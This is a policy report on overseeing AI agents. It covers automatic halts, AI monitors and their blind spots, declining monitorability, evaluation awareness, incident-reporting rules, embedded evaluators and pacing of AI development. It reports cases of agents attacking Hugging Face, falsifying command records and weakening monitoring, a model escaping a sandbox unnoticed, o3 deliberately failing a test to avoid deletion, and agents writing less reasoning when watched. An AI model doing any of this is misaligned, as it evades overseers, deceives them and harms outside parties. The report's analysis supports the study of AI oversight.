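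Regulators responded with automatic pauses for individual shares. Under the version introduced in 2013, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. On 24 August 2015, US markets had 1,278 trading pauses, which made it hard to work out the value of funds holding the paused shares. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. The rule closed them twice in four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

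Markets are easier to oversee than AI agents. A closed market is in a known safe state, because people keep the shares they have and can trade again later. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's database may leave it unusable. Markets also have an authority that can halt trading everywhere, whereas many companies run AI agents and nobody can halt all of them. Exchanges can watch prices for trouble and cancel bad trades afterwards, but no single number measures the harm an agent is doing, and nobody can undo a leak of private data.

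A pause also does less to change an agent's behavior than a market's. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return, but an agent that resumes with the same task and access will probably try again, as OpenAI's agents did after the package server was repaired. An automatic halt for agents is therefore mainly useful because it gives people time to find out what went wrong, and the agent has to stay off until they do.

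### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An automatic stop requires a system that can judge an action in seconds. Simple rules can enforce a spending limit, but they can't determine whether the user wanted a folder deleted. Companies therefore increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its chain of thought or both. Monitoring is then no longer limited by the speed of human review, but people have to trust the monitor.

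They can partly test whether that trust is justified. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking Claude Code's auto mode with invented examples of harmful behavior. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On examples Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company therefore has to retest a monitor after each change, as it does a model.

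The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a dangerous action approved. This kind of monitor can catch a harmful action even when the agent hides its reasons, but it may miss a harmless-looking action with a bad purpose. A second monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought could catch such actions.

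Two monitors help less if they make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, nearly 10% could still get past both.

A monitor's honesty is harder to test than its accuracy. Ajeya Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not confirm that the AI agents helping them were honest. Human spot checks therefore remain necessary. If people reviewed 100 of the monitor's decisions at random each day, they could find frequent mistakes without reading all 10 million, but they would probably miss a monitor that fails only in rare and important cases.

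### Models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, the institute warned in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews that monitorability could decline as models improved (introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). On 2 December, it published measurements from its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

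One of these properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out its work. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only problems that would take six. As models can do more without a written chain of thought, reading it becomes a less informative way to monitor them.

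Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though this remained difficult when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the test used explicit instructions, it measures how well models can omit content, not how often they do so in ordinary work.

Another experiment tested a monitor that had access only to the models' actions. Models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, and AISI counted how often they succeeded without raising an alert. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An even newer model from a developer that AISI did not name reached 32%.

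The 45% covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A strong sandbox and a monitor can therefore support each other, because a model that has to do more to get out is easier to notice.

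Developers have reported similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become significantly harder to monitor. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter their own records and weaken monitoring inside the company, although their reasoning remained readable in these cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. Monitors remain useful, especially against behavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but AISI saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse by itself.

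### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean that it was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit used tools that examine the model's internal activity to look for an effect on its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

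Besides behaving better when it suspects a test, a model might hide an ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test after seeing a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed the test.

An agent's suspicion that it is being watched can also affect monitoring after deployment. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored. A company that tells its agents about its monitoring may therefore have less reasoning to check.

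The 96% would be less worrying if the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work. It would then have no reliable way to tell a test from real use, so its behavior in tests would still be a fair guide to its behavior elsewhere. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, good test results would be much weaker evidence. Developers could measure this rate by searching the model's written reasoning in records of ordinary use, though they would miss any suspicion it doesn't write down.

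## Reporting deadlines, embedded evaluators and powers to intervene

When a monitor catches an AI agent misbehaving, only the company that runs it finds out. Governments and possible victims have to wait for the company to tell them, unless they notice the harm themselves or have someone inside the company.

### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with their most capable models "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds deadlines that depend on the type of harm. A separate duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). California's SB 53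 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Start of the clock | Recipient | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Disputed |
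| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | As above | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Covered |
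| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | The company learns of the incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Covered |

Under the Code, a company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, as the Dutch organization ALLAI (2025) points out. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

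California sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the state also requires large developers to send it regular summaries of the risks they see in internal use of their models, which gives officials some information even when no incident has occurred.

A clear reporting deadline can fail if the law is vague about which incidents must be reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The United States has had the same problem with ordinary cyberattacks. *Democratic Governance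 of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The table shows when a report on the July 2026 attack would have been due under each of the three sets of deadlines if they had applied. The due date depends far more on which event starts the countdown than on the number of days allowed.

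| Event that starts the clock | New York (72 hours) | EU Code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to OpenAI's test agents | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents had taken over the package server | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 11 July: confidential data first leaks from Hugging Face | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

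For the attack itself, the reporting period began on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that it also told the AI Office. A company can therefore meet all three deadlines and still leave the public unaware of its role for ten days after the first leak. A shorter deadline would not fix this, because nobody at OpenAI knew on 11 July that there was anything to report. It would also have made little difference to the unauthorized access that Anthropic took seven months to find, since cutting the deadline from 15 days to two would have saved 13 days out of more than 200.

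Earlier warnings offered a better chance to intervene. If OpenAI had treated its 5 July discovery as a serious cybersecurity breach, its report under the Code would have been due on 10 July, the day before the leak. The AI Office would have had a few hours to understand the report, and its enforcement powers had not yet begun. OpenAI also had no outside victim to report, and its leaders saw the problem as a software flaw. According to OpenAI, they reported that flaw on 6 July to JFrog, the maker of the package server. Security teams have a routine for reporting software flaws, which worked within a day, but nobody had a similar routine for reporting what the agents had been doing.

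California's law might not have covered the attack. It caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. Some agents falsified records of their commands, but the state would also have to show that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Herbosch considers the attack reportable under the EU Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

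One part of the Code could speed up detection by requiring signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports, and to give third parties a way to report them. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If that had prompted OpenAI to search its own logs, it might have found its agents before 19 July, when others used leftover keys to break into OpenAI's systems.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

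An evaluator who already works inside the company doesn't have to wait for a report. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. This was the first step in a wider plan to slow AI progress. The evaluators would come from an organization such as METR and have continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

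Embedded evaluators could have seen several warnings at OpenAI. On 13 May, almost two months before the attack, an agent in a training run used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Different teams saw the later warnings in May and June. An evaluator who could read all the teams' reports might have connected the warnings, but would have had to recognize their importance among many routine cases of cheating.

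Evaluators could also press a concern that managers would prefer to drop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator would have less to lose by challenging such a decision than an employee with a career at the company to consider, provided that somebody else pays the evaluator and they can take the matter further.

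Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. US law gives these supervisors access to the bank's records, and the bank can't make them leave, but they don't always act in time. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Embedded evaluators at an AI company would start with less power than bank supervisors, because they could report a danger but not order the company to deal with it.

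The best evidence of how this might work at Anthropic is METR's eleven-week study of the company's research speed, which began before Amodei's essay and continued after it. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but the access was voluntary, so the company also decided its limits. It redacted much of the evidence and dropped one of the planned checks.

### Investigations after an incident

Embedded evaluators would also be well placed to begin an investigation. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log every serious case of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions, and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents at large developers by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

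Under METR's proposal, investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR and Redwood Research staff's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this because the investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack.

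METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts. A full investigation may finish too late to influence the next model. The investigators at OpenAI published their report on 26 August, and the company released GPT-6 Astra eight days later. One of the models that attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, although its later training was different. If the investigation had taken three months, customers would have been using Astra for weeks before anyone knew whether it shared the cause of the attack.

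### Depending on the company's goodwill

Evaluators get much of their information from employees, so they depend on employees feeling free to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

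The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Companies do have secrets that staff should not pass on, including security flaws an attacker could use. But other employees now know that contact with an outside evaluator can become part of a dispute that ends in dismissals. Some will say less as a result, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

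Whistleblower laws may not protect employees who take concerns to embedded evaluators. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but it does not mention private evaluators. A legislature could add embedded evaluators to that list. Companies could also agree in writing, before any dispute, what employees may tell evaluators.

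The EU can compel a developer to give evaluators access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the weights, and to make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and must consider any contracts they had with developers in the previous 12 months. Considering these contracts protects the experts' independence but could rule out some of the people who know frontier models best. Unlike embedded evaluators, these experts would be present only for a particular evaluation, so they are less likely to notice a problem that nobody has reported.

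### The White House accord and the hotline

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
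2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord covers training, which the EU Act does not clearly do. This matters because OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training runs, two months before the attack. The final layer could also have helped at OpenAI, because a board committee that received reports from several teams might have learned of the message board before July. But the accord has no penalty for ignoring it and no deadline for putting the controls in place. It creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's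 adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely solved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves room for later laws. If those meetings produce a common definition of an incident, they could help future legislators, because the lack of one has delayed reporting rules elsewhere.

The United States and China announced a hotline for AI incidents in the same month. It could help officials avoid the international crisis that Schneier described by letting them explain that an attack like the one on Hugging Face was an accident. But they must first know whose agents are responsible, which took OpenAI nine days to determine. The other side must also answer the call, and China's defense minister declined one from the US defense secretary after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

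### Who can order a stop in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict or recall them. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it must make an initial finding that the company has broken the AI Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The implementing regulation sets no minimum period before such an order, so the Commission could issue one within days. A fine takes longer because the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

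The Commission has moved slowly. It sent its first requests for information in August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's public disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

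None of this shows how fast the Commission would act in an emergency, because the attack had ended before the Commission's powers took effect. Staffing could slow its response. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, or about one safety employee for each company that received the August requests.

The larger doubt is whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu argues that the duties to test models and report incidents therefore may not apply to a model that a company never intended to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers consulted in October agreed that the Act does not cover testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg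 that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's case looks stronger for OpenAI's other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack. Even a clear court victory over the research model might achieve little, because an order to keep a model off the market has no effect on a company that only wants to use it internally. To stop a similar attack in progress, the Commission would need the power to halt a test or training run, and someone inside the company to tell it that one was going wrong.

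### Testing by the US government before release

The US government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. Its export-control directive of June 2026 reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to end access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign users and are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe. In August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary arrangement for government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public can't check which models it covers.

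Two companies have proposed mandatory testing. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would require CAISI, the federal testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests.

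OpenAI's plan also sets a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI misses it for lack of staff or computers, the developer may release the model without penalty. The rule has a fair rationale, since without it a slow agency could keep a useful and safe model from the public for months. Khan objects that the rule makes oversight weakest when CAISI is busiest, because developers may release models that an overworked CAISI has not finished reviewing.

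Suppose CAISI can finish two evaluations a month and has 30 days for each. If companies submit two models a month, it can evaluate them all. If faster research raises submissions to six a month, four models a month go on sale without a completed evaluation. If every model had to wait for its result instead, the queue would grow by four a month. After half a year, 24 models would be waiting, and CAISI would need a year to evaluate them.

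Neither default makes up for a lasting shortage of evaluators. But if their models have to wait, companies will want Congress to give CAISI more staff, whereas they lose nothing from the shortage if their models go on sale anyway. Khan's suggestion of a limited extension instead of automatic release would help with a temporary rush. CAISI could also examine the models with the largest gains in ability first and minor updates later.

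Automatic permission can work when the regulator can refuse it. In the United States, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration orders a hold. An official who sees a serious danger on day 29 can still stop the trial. Under OpenAI's plan, an official who found a serious danger in a model could only publish a warning, whether or not the evaluation finished on time.

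If Congress adopts a deadline, when the clock starts will matter here too. A developer that supplies the wrong version of a model, or a slow connection to it, could use up much of the 30 days before testing properly begins. Starting the clock only when CAISI has working access, and pausing it while CAISI waits for the developer's answers, would remove the incentive to delay.

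## Pauses, waiting periods and limits on the pace of development

The queue of unreviewed models would also shrink if companies built new models more slowly. Supporters call this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to leaving off a giant rocket engine.

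### What each measure would stop

| Measure | What stops | What can go on | What an auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All work that makes frontier models more capable | Serving customers with existing models | That no chips are training or improving models |
| Delay to one training run | That run, until a date or until the company meets a condition | Research, experiments and other training | That the run has not started |
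| Waiting period | Use of a new model for AI research, for a fixed time | Tests, safety work, and research with older models | Which model did which work |
| Cap on computing power | AI research beyond a fixed share of the company's chips | Research within that share | What all the chips are doing |
| Safety condition | Training or using a more capable model without evidence that it is safe | Any progress with good enough evidence | Whether the evidence is good enough |

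The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has worked out several of these measures in detail. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest enforcing a full pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. Any training run would then break the rule, so an auditor would not have to judge what the run was for. The group sees a full pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

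Delaying one training run is the narrowest measure. An auditor can check the company's records for the run, but the company could do much of the same work under another name, for example by training an existing model further.

A waiting period delays the use of a new model in the research that produces its successors. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for this research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also describes a "freeze", which bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research, however old it is.

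Someone has to decide which models trigger a waiting period. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 were too close to tell apart on Anthropic's index, so the company could argue either way about whether the newer model advanced the frontier. If every change to a model restarts the wait, a company that updates its model weekly can never use it for research. But if changes never restart the wait, the model used afterward may differ from the one that people studied.

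Under a cap on computing power, a company could pass off capability research as safety research, because the two can look alike. In Lifland and colleagues' example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. It must also publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so if it secretly used that share to make its models more capable, it would give the improvements to its competitors.

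The last measure lets capability grow only as fast as companies can show that it is safe. Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) to 1% per month, which would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). They consider such a rule ideal if regulators could apply it well, since it would not restrict safe progress. But nobody can yet measure existential risk to within a percentage point, and Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect gains in ability.

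### From the 2023 letter to the essays of November 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI systems, as AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* recounts. No leading developer stopped. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He thinks studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

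In late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because the request was for the means to slow down, people could sign without agreeing on when to use them.

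In September, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian ones.

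Altman also supported a slowdown, and told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. President Trump did not support a slowdown. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

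On 30 November, the heads of both companies published essays. Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips or filter data. He wants a rule that allows such help but keeps models from building their own successors without human understanding. For pacing, he favors a safety condition, under which the government could block a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

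In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Comparing the essays in *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) writes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how far ahead of people it gets.

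OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4, which is a better score. A developer can calculate perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone connects the model to tools, so a limit based on it could take effect early.

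But perplexity misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Running 1,000 copies that share what they learn does not change the score, and cooperation between agents was central to the attack on Hugging Face. Perplexity therefore works better as an early warning than as the only limit.

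OpenAI's proposal is also incomplete. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The essay does say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. By that standard, the limit may be close, because AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

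### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models, the second such halt in three months. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Both incidents may have contributed to the decision.

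OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A condition is better than a fixed date because it gives engineers as long as they need, but OpenAI also decides whether it has met the condition. Altman and Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though the company still released GPT-6.2 Astra 53 days later.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security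 issues in its internal systems. That number is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, but it shows that the company had useful work to do.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This gives reviewers much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic allowed before using Mythos Preview internally, but half as long as the 20 business days in the EU Code's guidance. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time.

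The 14 days are not a full review window, because the promise does not require anyone to test the model in that time or to approve its use on day 15. It also lets staff use the model for other work from the first day, and a model can attack outside systems while doing work unrelated to AI research. The waiting period would improve safety more if Anthropic combined it with a blocking evaluation like the one OpenAI describes, so that a bad result kept the model out of research for longer.

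### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far different measures would delay two milestones. One is full automation of AI research, and the other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates for waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
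|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates come from a model in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI sooner. For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so its effect could be smaller. The 14-day figures also assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

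As a simplified example of how a wait slows this loop, suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and building the next model always takes 160 days of work at the original speed. During a 14-day wait, researchers keep using the previous model, so research runs at half the speed the new model would allow.

| New model | Days to build without a wait | Days to build with a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
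| First | 80 | 87 |
| Second | 40 | 47 |
| Third | 20 | 27 |
| Fourth | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 150 | 178 |

Each 14-day wait delays development by only seven days because the older model keeps working at half the new model's speed. Those seven days lengthen the first round by 9% and the fourth by 70%. A waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is slow but a large effect when new models arrive every few weeks. This supports Amodei's argument that even a short wait prevents the fastest form of the loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor immediately.

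Delaying a training run slows progress much less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's researchers keep working during the delay, with help from its existing models, and can run experiments on the chips reserved for the training run. The run can then use any improvements they find before it starts, so the next model will be better than it would have been without the delay. Losing two or three days out of 42 means that progress continues at about 93% to 95% of its usual pace.

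Lifland's estimate seems to conflict with Amodei's description of the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic loses six weeks of having a new model to sell and only a few days of research progress. The delay would then do fairly little harm to Anthropic's position in the long race, but it would also give the world little extra time. Its main benefit is better security, which Lifland's estimate does not measure.

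Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting AI research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing power for this research, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that less computing power means slower progress. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14. However, the model assumes that better algorithms always require more computing power for experiments, so it excludes the case that most worries supporters of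 pacing, in which AI improves its own software quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as a company grows. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example doubled its chips every year, 15% of the total would equal its old research budget after about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research computing down.

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would add "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The 14-day wait provides between 4% and 8% of a year, and the 60 to 90 days he wants in law would provide less than half a year. Among the measures with an estimate, only the cap comes near the delay he hoped for.

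### Whether people would use the time well

A slowdown helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Amodei argues that today's models are capable enough for researchers to study directly how alignment fails. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument, because researchers could not have learned from any 2023 model how a large group of agents comes to attack another company.

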